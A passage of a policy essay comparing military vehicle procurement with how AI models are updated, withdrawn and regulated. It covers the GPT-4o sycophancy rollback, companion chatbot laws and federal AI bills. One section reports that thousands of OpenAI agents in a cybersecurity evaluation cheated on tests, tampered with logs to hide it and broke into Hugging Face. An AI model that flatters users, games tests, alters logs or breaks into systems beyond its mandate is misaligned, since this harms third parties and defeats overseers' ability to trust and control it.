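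The Army had also used emergency war funding to put off such questions about other equipment. By January 2011 it had reviewed 484 kinds of equipment rushed to the wars. It had chosen 30 to keep permanently and was still paying for 328 out of war funds. Army officials told GAO that they had yet to make the difficult decision about whether to keep most of these, and that they could not afford them without the war money.

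The plan shrank once that money began to decline. Time reported that the Army would keep only 8,000 MRAPs and the Marines 1,200 of their 4,000, leaving a surplus worth some $15 billion. According to The Washington Times (2014), the Pentagon offered 13,000 to allies for free, and almost 200 had gone to American police departments within a few months. Alan Estevez, a senior acquisition official, called the MRAP a great vehicle but expensive to maintain, partly because its makers had not built it to last. The U.S. Army's *The 'OTHER' Acquisition Phase* describes a transfer of about 400 more MRAPs, all Caiman models, for long-term loan to police and rescue teams.

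Many MRAPs never left Afghanistan. A Pentagon spokesman told West Hawaii Today that crushing and disposing of one there cost about $12,000, compared with $250,000 to $450,000 to ship it home and rebuild it. Disposal was still going on in July 2026, when *DLA saves Army millions with Italy in-country MRAP demilitarization* (Joy, 2026) described a plan to destroy nearly 90 in Italy by the autumn.

The case for buying the MRAP rests on the lives it saved in use, so scrapping it after the war does not prove that the purchase was a mistake. But the disposal does show that a big fleet is not enough to create lasting lock-in. By 2014 there was no large MRAP production line to defend, and no planned successor depended on the vehicle. Most of the Army's MRAPs were also due to go into storage, where few soldiers would get used to them. The Humvee, which survived, had a factory, suppliers in nearly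 every state and decades of routine use.

### Trading weight for speed

On 1 May 2025, the Army's two leaders announced in *Letter to the Force* (Driscoll and George, 2025) that the Army would stop buying the Humvee and the JLTV. They wrote that cheap autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors were changing the battlefield, and that the Army was "trading weight for speed". It would convert all its infantry brigades into lighter "mobile" brigades.

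The Army bought the JLTV in batches, so its leaders said that they could end purchases by not ordering another batch and would owe no cancellation costs. The Army also owned the technical data for the design, which had allowed it to move production from Oshkosh to AM General in 2023 after a competition. Both arrangements suggest that lock-in to a supplier depends partly on what the buyer negotiates at the start.

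But other people still depended on the Army's orders. The head of the Marine Corps said that nobody had consulted the Marines, who plan to replace all their Humvees with JLTVs and now expect to pay more for each one. Congress also objected. *Army buys 545 humvees following procurement cancellation* (Minadeo, 2025), published three months after the announcement, reported that the Army was spending $127 million on more Humvees, from an account Congress had increased for the purpose. Defense Daily's *Appropriators Restore Funding For Several Of Army's Planned Cuts, Rebuke JLTV Decision* reports that legislators then put money back into the 2026 budget, partly out of concern for the defence industry.

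The Army has not given up the plan. It asked for no JLTVs in its 2027 budget, while the Marines asked for 341 and the Air Force 106. But the Army is keeping the roughly 20,000 it has bought, and Yakym cites an Army statement that 55,000 Humvees will stay in the fleet until 2050, when the Humvee would have been in service for about 65 years.

Most of the Army's new purchases are Infantry Squad Vehicles, unarmoured trucks that carry nine soldiers and take 90 per cent of their parts from commercial products. The vehicle is based on a Chevrolet pickup, and a Black Hawk helicopter can carry it in a sling. The Army's target rose from 651 vehicles in 2019 to 2,593 in 2023 and 11,582 in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Army's Infantry Squad Vehicle (ISV)* (2026). *US Army, GM Defense agree to add 12,000 Infantry Squad Vehicles* (Terrill, 2026) reports that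 the Army expanded its orders to nearly 12,000 in October. Two weeks later, the Army asked whether manufacturers could deliver about 21,000 in two versions, according to *US Army queries industry's ability to build 21,000 Infantry Squad Vehicles* (Peck, 2026). An executive at the manufacturer, GM Defense, expects soldiers to find new uses for the vehicles once they have them, and habits formed this way begin to create lock-in.

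The Army needed years of casualties to tighten its standard of protection for light infantry, but it has loosened that standard because of soldiers' feedback, field experiments and a forecast about future wars. Pentagon testers concluded in 2021 that the squad vehicle was effective for carrying troops where they faced little opposition, but had limitations in combat. By 2023 the manufacturer had made it much more reliable, but the testers had not changed their assessment of how well it survives attack.

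The Army may still be right, because a V-shaped hull offers little protection against a drone that attacks from above, and a vehicle that can leave the road is harder to ambush. A squad vehicle with its equipment also cost about $242,000 in the 2026 budget request, a third of what the Marines expected to pay for a JLTV in 2027. But if an enemy goes back to burying bombs, soldiers in squad vehicles will be about as exposed as those who drove into Iraq in 2003. Lamb and colleagues predicted in 2009 that, unless a Secretary of Defense stepped in, the services would abandon the MRAP once memories of the war faded, as they had abandoned armoured Humvees after earlier interventions.

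### What an AI developer can change after release

A developer can change a hosted AI model for all its users within hours, whereas the Army needed years to armour its Humvees in Iraq, so a vehicle fleet may seem a poor guide to AI. A hosted model runs on computers that the developer controls, and people use it over the internet. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

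This advantage makes waiting for evidence much less harmful for many faults, but it applies only to the parts of a system that the developer still controls.

| Part of the system | Who can change it after release | What the change does not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer, for everyone at once | Answers and code that people have already used |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer | Harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise |
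| Permissions to use files, accounts and tools | The developer and the customer | Actions the system has already taken |
| Access to the service | The developer | People who open new accounts or go elsewhere |
| Published weights | Anyone with a copy, for that copy only | Every other copy |
| Products built on the model | The companies that sell them | Versions that customers do not update |
| Data already exposed | Nobody | All copies of the data |

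Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that publishes them can later offer an improved version, but can't make people install it or delete the old one. Anyone with a copy can also remove outside filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Publishing weights is closer to publishing a blueprint than to selling a truck, which the manufacturer can recall and the owner can have crushed.

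In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. The weights stayed online, and American companies were soon running R1 on their own computers. The order may still have achieved its purpose, because the authority was worried about personal data reaching DeepSeek, and a copy run elsewhere need not send any. It would have achieved far less if the danger had come from the model's own capabilities.

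A check before release is the only one certain to reach every copy of an open-weight model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes Chinese regulation as concentrated on checks before release. Developers of public-facing services that could influence public opinion must first register their models and pass a security assessment. But these rules mainly cover content and security rather than catastrophic risks, and official guidance acknowledges that people can misuse open-source models.

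Permanence also has benefits. Researchers can study a published model for as long as they like, and a business that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that the developer will withdraw it. These benefits are a good reason to publish many models, but the same permanence makes a dangerous model impossible to recall.

Even with a hosted model, an update does not undo the effects of earlier outputs. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that an AI system's output can pass quickly through automated steps into decisions that are hard to reverse. They also mention that a federal court penalised two American lawyers for a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. A better model might not have invented the cases, but releasing one after the brief was filed would not have undone the filing.

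### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Its stated aim was to simplify ChatGPT rather than make it safer, by replacing a confusing list of models with one system that would automatically adjust its reasoning time to each question.

Many users protested at once. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others missed its warm manner or had come to regard it as a companion. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying customers, and by mid-month they could select it again. Altman conceded that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake, and said OpenAI would give plenty of notice before any future withdrawal.

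OpenAI gave that notice on 29 January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of its newer models. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 0.1 per cent could be several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

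OpenAI thus took 190 days to complete a withdrawal that it could technically have made in one. The obstacle was mainly habit, since the company owned the model, controlled every copy and had a successor ready. The delay may also have done harm. In November 2025, while OpenAI was still offering GPT-4o to paying customers, seven lawsuits alleged that the model had contributed to suicides or severe delusions.

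A developer that had found a serious danger might not have given way as OpenAI did. OpenAI had removed the model for convenience, so it had little reason to resist its customers, who might have accepted a removal for safety more readily. A regulator could also have refused to let the model return. But the users who objected most were often the ones who depended on the model most, so a developer that withdraws a model because people have become too attached to it should expect the strongest opposition from the people it is trying to protect.

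### Contracts, spending and the next model

Businesses seem to be tied more closely to suppliers than to particular models. In July 2025 the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, published a survey of companies that build on language models. In the previous year 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, 23 per cent had changed nothing and 11 per cent had changed supplier. This is encouraging for safety fixes that come as part of an upgrade, but less so if a regulator has to suspend a supplier altogether, because most customers would have no recent practice in leaving one.

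Governments are building up the same kind of dependence. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, agreed deals under which OpenAI and Anthropic offered agencies their chatbots for $1. A low price makes a product easy to adopt, but it does not reduce the later cost of rewriting procedures and retraining staff. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over the limits the company set on military use, and Anthropic challenged the government in court. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase the models out, an official allowance for how long it might take to replace a hosted model once people had built it into their work.

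Spending commitments create a different pressure, because a company with large fixed payments loses more by suspending sales and so has a stronger motive to dispute a warning or settle for a filter. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026 the company was reportedly telling investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the change suggests that not all of the first was binding. However, the spending commits developers more to selling AI services than to any particular version, because a data centre can run a safer model as easily as a dangerous one, whereas a Humvee factory could not simply switch to MRAPs.

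Plans for the next model can speed up or delay changes to the current one. GPT-5 made OpenAI keener to withdraw GPT-4o. But a team that expects a better model in a few weeks may decide that the current one is not worth repairing. That is often sensible for such a short wait, as opposed to the fourteen years the Marines spent waiting for the JLTV. It becomes risky when the release date slips, or when each new model has its own fault and the team puts off the repair again.

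### When a fast update is not enough

Fast updates therefore help most when one developer hosts the model, the harm has not yet spread beyond it, and customers can tolerate the change. The developer must also notice the fault and know how to fix it. A new filter can be released in an afternoon, but if nobody knows how to make the model reliably refuse a dangerous request, the only quick remedy may be to switch off a feature or the whole model. Customer resistance and lost revenue matter most in that situation.

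It is hard to judge from public records how often such remedies work. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 media reports from three databases of AI incidents and classified the responses described in 6,893 of them. They had to add four categories, including restrictions on a system, legal action and denial, to an existing list of safety measures. In each database, between 77 and 81 per cent of the classified reports contained at least one of the added types. But the researchers recorded what the media reported, not whether companies kept their promises or whether the harm stopped. A count of announced withdrawals would have included the removal of GPT-4o in August 2025, even though paying customers got it back within days.

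Fast software updates also spread faults quickly. Mechanics fitted armour kits one vehicle at a time, so inspectors could catch a fault before the whole fleet was fitted. OpenAI's April 2025 update reached ChatGPT's users about as quickly as the correction did. Some of the company's testers had felt beforehand that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its other tests and users' ratings looked good.

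## Whether visible incidents have tightened AI rules

OpenAI could withdraw the update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days because nobody else had to agree. A change in the law needs votes and signatures, and often takes a year or more to come into effect. If legislators also wait for visible harm before they start, the response comes even later.

Responses to an incident differ in how binding they are. Announcements, such as bills, speeches and voluntary pledges, bind nobody. A company can change its product, but it can also undo the change. An enforceable rule lets a court or an agency penalise whoever breaks it. By early December 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face had led to many announcements but no federal law, while the deaths of teenagers who used companion chatbots had led to enforceable laws in two states.

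### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, through a cybersecurity evaluation. Chris Painter, president of the non-profit evaluator METR, later told senators that roughly 1,200 of the agents began using a common message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. He described the break-in as an offshoot of that larger effort.

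Legislators had considered loss of control over AI systems well before July. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most capable models to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports his objection that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft in Congress that would have overridden state AI laws for three years and that a safety group thought too weak.

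The first new bill came within the month. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, unveiled a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). They could probably move so quickly because the idea of a compulsory off switch was at least two years old.

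The Stop Rogue AI Act followed on 3 September. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for organisations that use AI agents. Under the standards, these organisations would keep a continuous inventory of their agents, check what the agents do and record it in logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

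Better logs would have helped with agents that interfere with records. But the bill mainly covers agents that businesses and public bodies run on their own networks, whereas the break-in began inside a developer's test. The bill would have applied to OpenAI mostly in its role as a federal contractor. Several technology companies supported the bill, perhaps because it requires little of most of them.

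### Why Congress passed nothing

The most promising effort was a set of private talks between Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar and Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce a bill within a week.

The senators seem to have been responding mainly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, rather than to the break-in, according to people who knew of the talks, cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Because his resignation was a warning rather than an incident, the talks were, on this account, a step towards anticipatory tightening. Still, the senators had spent the summer reading about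 rogue agents, which may have made them more receptive to his warning.

US senators considered a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Disagreements over how far to go surfaced within a day of the first hopeful report. By 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar were telling Everett and Gold that no committee would act before the November elections (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

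Other AI bills did no better. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) described three Senate proposals in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, including one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence, and found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Mark Warner tried to advance an AI safety bill at the end of the month, but a Republican objection blocked it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Two of his other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax office, passed the Senate.

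The break-in had more influence on a hearing that Josh Hawley, a Republican, chaired on 30 September. He had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with 16 questions about the attack, and said Altman had declined to testify. Hawley proposed that developers pay for the damage their systems cause.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing law might allow this through claims of negligence, defective products or unfair business practices, but he expected years of confusing court decisions. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually depends on proving what a person intended, and it is possible that nobody at OpenAI intended what the agents did. Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents kill or injure someone or damage critical infrastructure.

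The advantage of this kind of liability over a technical standard is that legislators don't have to know in advance which safeguard works. Its weakness is that it applies only after harm has occurred. A developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, but that reason is weaker if the damage could exceed what the company is worth or if nobody can trace the damage to the developer's agents.

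At the hearing, senators disagreed about what China would do. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause if America did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, also worried about falling behind. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents operate unchecked. Neither side had much evidence, but the worry about falling behind gave senators who took the break-in seriously a reason to hesitate over strict rules.

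By the next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). In October, Democrats added a House draft to make it easier to sue developers and a Senate framework for catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

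None of these proposals had become law by early December.

### What the states did

California acted sooner, on 9 September, when Newsom signed two bills on auditing AI systems. "The concerns raised in recent incidents reinforce what California has long recognized," he said, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The first, SB 813, has a state agency designate independent organisations to assess AI models. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, so a developer can decline an assessment. The second, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the bill covers. This rule is enforceable, but it binds auditors rather than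 developers. It starts about two and a half years after the break-in, compared with the two years the Marines waited for the first deliveries under the MRAP programme.

The break-in also did not produce either bill. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, and SB 813 carries out a recommendation from an expert panel that Newsom had appointed. Newsom said the incidents "reinforce" an existing view, which is probably accurate. They may still have influenced his decision to sign, since he had vetoed a stricter bill two years earlier and a software industry association opposed these two. The association argued that California would be setting its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI said on the day he signed the bills that it supported both, which made it easier for him to disregard the association.

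Illinois had already gone further with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its legislature passed in May, two months before the break-in, and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that large AI companies must write plans for reducing risks and undergo independent audits every year. Pritzker justified the law by citing the growing power of AI systems and the federal government's unwillingness to act, rather than a particular disaster. The law is therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI rules tighten only after visible harm. California's 2025 law on frontier models was also in place before July. The Governor of California (2025) presented it as a way for companies and the public to report critical safety incidents.

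The fastest way to enforce any rule against OpenAI was a lawsuit under existing law. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued under California's computer-access law, seeking no money, only a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's computers. According to Liu, OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious. The filing itself does not bind OpenAI or warn other developers, though a judgment could do both.

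| Response | Date in 2026 | Force by early December |
|---|---|---|
| House "kill switch" bill | 23 July | Proposal |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | 3 September | Proposal, voluntary for most organisations |
| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September | Law from January 2027, voluntary for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September | Law, binds auditors from 2029 |
| Senate talks on a duty of care | September | Stalled |
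| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's suit against OpenAI | 29 September | Claim under existing law |
| Hawley–Murphy liability bill | By 1 October | Proposal |

### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character in long conversations. Italy's data protection authority saw the danger to children early. In February 2023 it ordered the maker of one such chatbot, Replika, to stop processing Italians' personal data, partly because of that danger. American regulators took no comparable action.

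A year later a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The death became a visible incident only in October 2024, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. Two families in Texas sued in December. Character.AI announced new safety measures around the time of each suit, including a separate model for teenagers and messages that directed users to a suicide helpline. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his death, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

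New York passed the first state law on AI companions in May 2025, and it took effect in November. Operators must have a way to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help, and must regularly remind them that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties.

A California state senator introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia's suit, and Garcia testified for it. Newsom signed it on 13 October as part of a set of child safety laws (Governor of California, 2025). The law requires chatbot operators to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and to remind minors to take breaks. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it would amount to a ban. That bill would have kept minors away from companion chatbots unless the operator could show that certain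 harms were not foreseeable.

This is a much clearer case of rules being tightened in response to an incident than the laws of September 2026. A mother whose son had died campaigned for a bill that dealt with what had happened to him, and the governor signed it within a year of her lawsuit. It took effect in January 2026, about 22 months after the boy's death.

Character.AI went further than SB 243 required. On 29 October 2025, sixteen days after Newsom signed the law, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, and it did so the next month. It cited questions from regulators and recent news reports. It was also defending several lawsuits, and two senators had just introduced a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these influenced the decision. The strictest protection for teenagers on the service was therefore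 a company policy, which Character.AI could relax, although SB 243 would still apply.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the families' suits on undisclosed terms. The settlements leave open whether Character.AI was liable, so they give other developers no ruling to follow. Pressure from regulators and the press may also have changed Character.AI's service as much as the lawsuits did. The settlements therefore do not show that the courts did what legislators would not.

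### The White House and tests before release

In May 2026 the Trump administration, which had opposed most AI regulation, turned towards testing the most capable models before release. It was responding to what new models could do, not to harm they had already done. According to the prediction, this kind of reason will not lead a government to act. But the White House postponed an executive order on the subject, and the change did not lead to an enforceable rule.

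By August it had a voluntary framework for reviewing models and had shared an outline with a handful of technology companies, but not with the public. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right asked it to publish the details, and the non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. Keeping the tests secret can be reasonable, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but keeping the procedure secret is harder to defend, because outsiders then cannot tell whether a model has failed or what happens if it does.

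The break-in gave the administration an obvious occasion to make testing compulsory, but it continued to prefer voluntary arrangements. In early September, American officials were urging other G20 members to take a hands-off approach too. On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also signed an executive order that day, but its purpose was to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the *Fact Sheet* (The White House, 2026).

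| | Companion chatbots | Break-in at Hugging Face | Federal tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | February 2023, Italian order on Replika | 2024, passage and veto of SB 1047 | By May 2026, capabilities of new models |
| Incident | February 2024, public in October 2024 | July 2026 | None needed |
| First proposal afterwards | January 2025 | 23 July 2026 | May 2026 |
| First company measure or pledge | October 2024 | September 2026 accord, not clearly a response | September 2026 accord |
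| First new enforceable rule | November 2025, New York | January 2029, for auditors only | None by early December 2026 |

So the prediction fails in its strict form, but the episodes also give little support to the view that governments act well in advance. The warning from Italy did not lead to an American law before a child had died. The capabilities that alarmed the White House led only to a framework that companies could ignore. Illinois is the main exception, though the value of its audits will depend on the auditors' access and independence.

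### What counts of incidents and laws can tell

A few episodes cannot establish a pattern, so it helps to count incidents and rules. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue used by Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025), recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than in 2023. American states passed 131 AI-related laws that year, up from 49, and federal agencies issued 59 AI-related regulations, up from 25.

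Incidents and rules rose together, but this does not show that one caused the other. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, far more people began to use AI. More use leads to more accidents and abuse, and it also gives legislators more reasons to write rules, including ones that promote AI or set up committees to study it. The catalogue also depends heavily on press reports, so its total grows when journalists take more interest in AI, even if the systems cause no more harm.

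A better test would follow individual incidents and record what changed afterwards, though it is hard to decide which changes to count as results. California's two auditing laws began as bills in early 2025, well before the July 2026 break-in, but the break-in may still have influenced Newsom's decision to sign them. The fairest approach is probably to record when each rule was first drafted, when it passed and whether its text changed after the incident. The catalogue that Popchanovska and colleagues built from media reports is not enough for this test, because a reported legal or company response need not involve a new rule.

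New York and California passed the first laws on companion chatbots, although the boy whose death led to the first suit against Character.AI lived in Florida. If incidents alone drove legislation, Florida would have been the likeliest state to act first.

Finally, any count omits unreported incidents. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the September hearing, worried that policymakers do not know how often AI agents misbehave, because many cases may never become public. If developers hide the failures most likely to lead to regulation, the public record will understate how many rules incidents would produce if all of them were known.

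### When accidents lead to rules

Other technologies have longer records, and political scientists have used them to explain why some disasters change the law and others don't. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the best known account. Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s, and concluded that major change usually needs three conditions at once. Officials must see a situation as a problem they ought to solve, somebody must have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood, the balance of power and organised interests must favour action. When these conditions coincide, a "policy window" opens, often briefly, and people who have been promoting a solution for years try to attach it to the current problem.

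In this account, an accident mainly supplies the first condition. It can make a problem impossible to ignore, but it cannot produce a proposal or remove an opponent's veto. Thomas Birkland reached a compatible result in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that the attention Congress paid to a disaster depended both on the damage and on whether organised groups were ready to use the event to argue for policy change.

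The reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down on 28 March 1979 after a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Nearby residents received, on average, less radiation than from a chest X-ray. The weakness was already known. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake but the reactor was running at low power. In February 1978 an engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote that operators needed new instructions. The company did not send them to its customers before the accident, which closely resembles what happened to the Marines' request for MRAPs.

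Hardly anyone was hurt, yet binding changes came quickly. Within about two months the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had ordered the owners of similar reactors to keep them shut down until they made certain changes. In 1980 it required emergency plans for the area around every plant and a long list of improvements to equipment and training. The commission could do this because it already licensed every commercial reactor in the country, so it needed no new law to order a shutdown.

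The harm was far greater at Chernobyl in April 1986. About thirty workers and firefighters died within months, and radioactive fallout spread across Europe. Here too, part of the fault was already known, because tests in 1983 at a reactor of the same type in Lithuania had shown that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power instead of reducing it. The Soviet authorities did not correct the design before the accident.

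The international response shows that a major disaster can still lead to weak rules. Governments agreed on a treaty within five months, but it only obliges them to notify one another of accidents that could affect other countries. A treaty on reactor safety came into force in 1996, ten years after the accident, and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on penalties. No international body had the power to close a reactor, and few governments wanted such a body. The Soviet Union modified its remaining reactors of this type and kept them running. American regulators concluded that they needed no immediate new rules because American reactors had a different design. That conclusion was sensible, but the same reasoning lets people dismiss an accident elsewhere whenever their own system looks different enough.

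The treaty on the ozone layer did not follow an accident. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured serious damage. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs over about a decade.

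The "ozone hole" made the problem vivid and may have been a visible incident. But scientists did not yet agree on its cause, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the talks were based on forecasts, not on the hole. Other conditions helped at least as much. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. Substitutes seemed achievable, and a worldwide limit would let a company invest in them without losing sales to cheaper CFCs.

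These cases suggest that the number of victims is a poor guide to whether rules will tighten. It seems to matter more whether a regulator has power over the product, a remedy already exists, and the industry can accept the change. The MRAP order fits this pattern, since deaths alone did not bring it about and it came only once a new defence secretary had evidence that the vehicles worked.

A weakness of Kingdon's framework is that anyone can call the political mood favourable once a bill has passed, or unfavourable once it has failed. To be useful, the framework has to rest on facts that observers can check beforehand, such as whether a complete text exists and who can block it.

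By that standard, the different results in 2025 and 2026 are not very surprising. Supporters of SB 243 had a named victim, a short bill with modest duties and a governor willing to sign it. He vetoed the stricter bill on the same day, which shows the limit of what he would accept. In September 2026, California again had finished bills and a governor willing to sign them.

Congress faced the problem without an agreed solution. With an election two months away, its members were choosing between an off switch, standards for agents, liability, a duty of care and a ban on superintelligence. The country has no AI counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that could have ordered changes in the meantime. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump still opposed regulation.

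The November elections changed only part of this. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) observes that members of the new Congress want stricter AI laws but that any bill has to survive a presidential veto. Londono welcomes this as a chance for light regulation. Unless the president changes his mind, supporters of a compulsory off switch or strict liability will need two-thirds of the votes in both chambers.

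## When it pays to act before an incident

Congress's failure to pass a law after the break-in at Hugging Face matters only if such a law would have done more good than harm. Many politicians, researchers and investors doubt that it would. They prefer to wait until they know which dangers are real. Critics of the MRAP made a similar argument.

### The case for waiting

A rule made before any harm occurs may guard against the wrong danger. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California raised this objection to SB 1047 in 2024, writing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. In his veto message, Newsom asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and criticises these and similar statements. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment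 firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants lawmakers to first establish how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect there to be time to act. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the central thesis of their essay "AI as Normal Technology" is that AI will affect the world gradually, over decades. If that is right, governments can watch problems develop and respond to each one. But a serious accident can happen before a system is widely used. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in a test and had no customers.

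Early rules can also burden useful products. The economist Joshua Gans (2024), who opposes delaying AI, cites a study of medical implants by Galasso and Luo, in which patenting fell by 35 per cent after it appeared that product liability law might be extended. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful inventions, but the drop suggests that even the prospect of a stricter rule can discourage invention.

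Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of several AI companies, objects to pre-release tests themselves in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026). He points out that the law punishes people for what they do, even though everyone is capable of crime. He also argues that no test before release can cover every tool a system may later use or every setting it may work in. He would hold AI to the same laws as people, assess systems continuously once they are in use, and avoid burdens that favour large companies over startups.

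The comparison with crime is weaker than it looks. A driving test can't cover every road, but it still keeps many dangerous drivers from getting a license, and Stoica accepts testing as a baseline. A faulty model can also do more harm than one bad driver, because a developer can run thousands of copies of it. His argument is a good reason to keep checking systems after release, but it gives little reason to skip checks beforehand.

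### Krepinevich and Wood on crash buying

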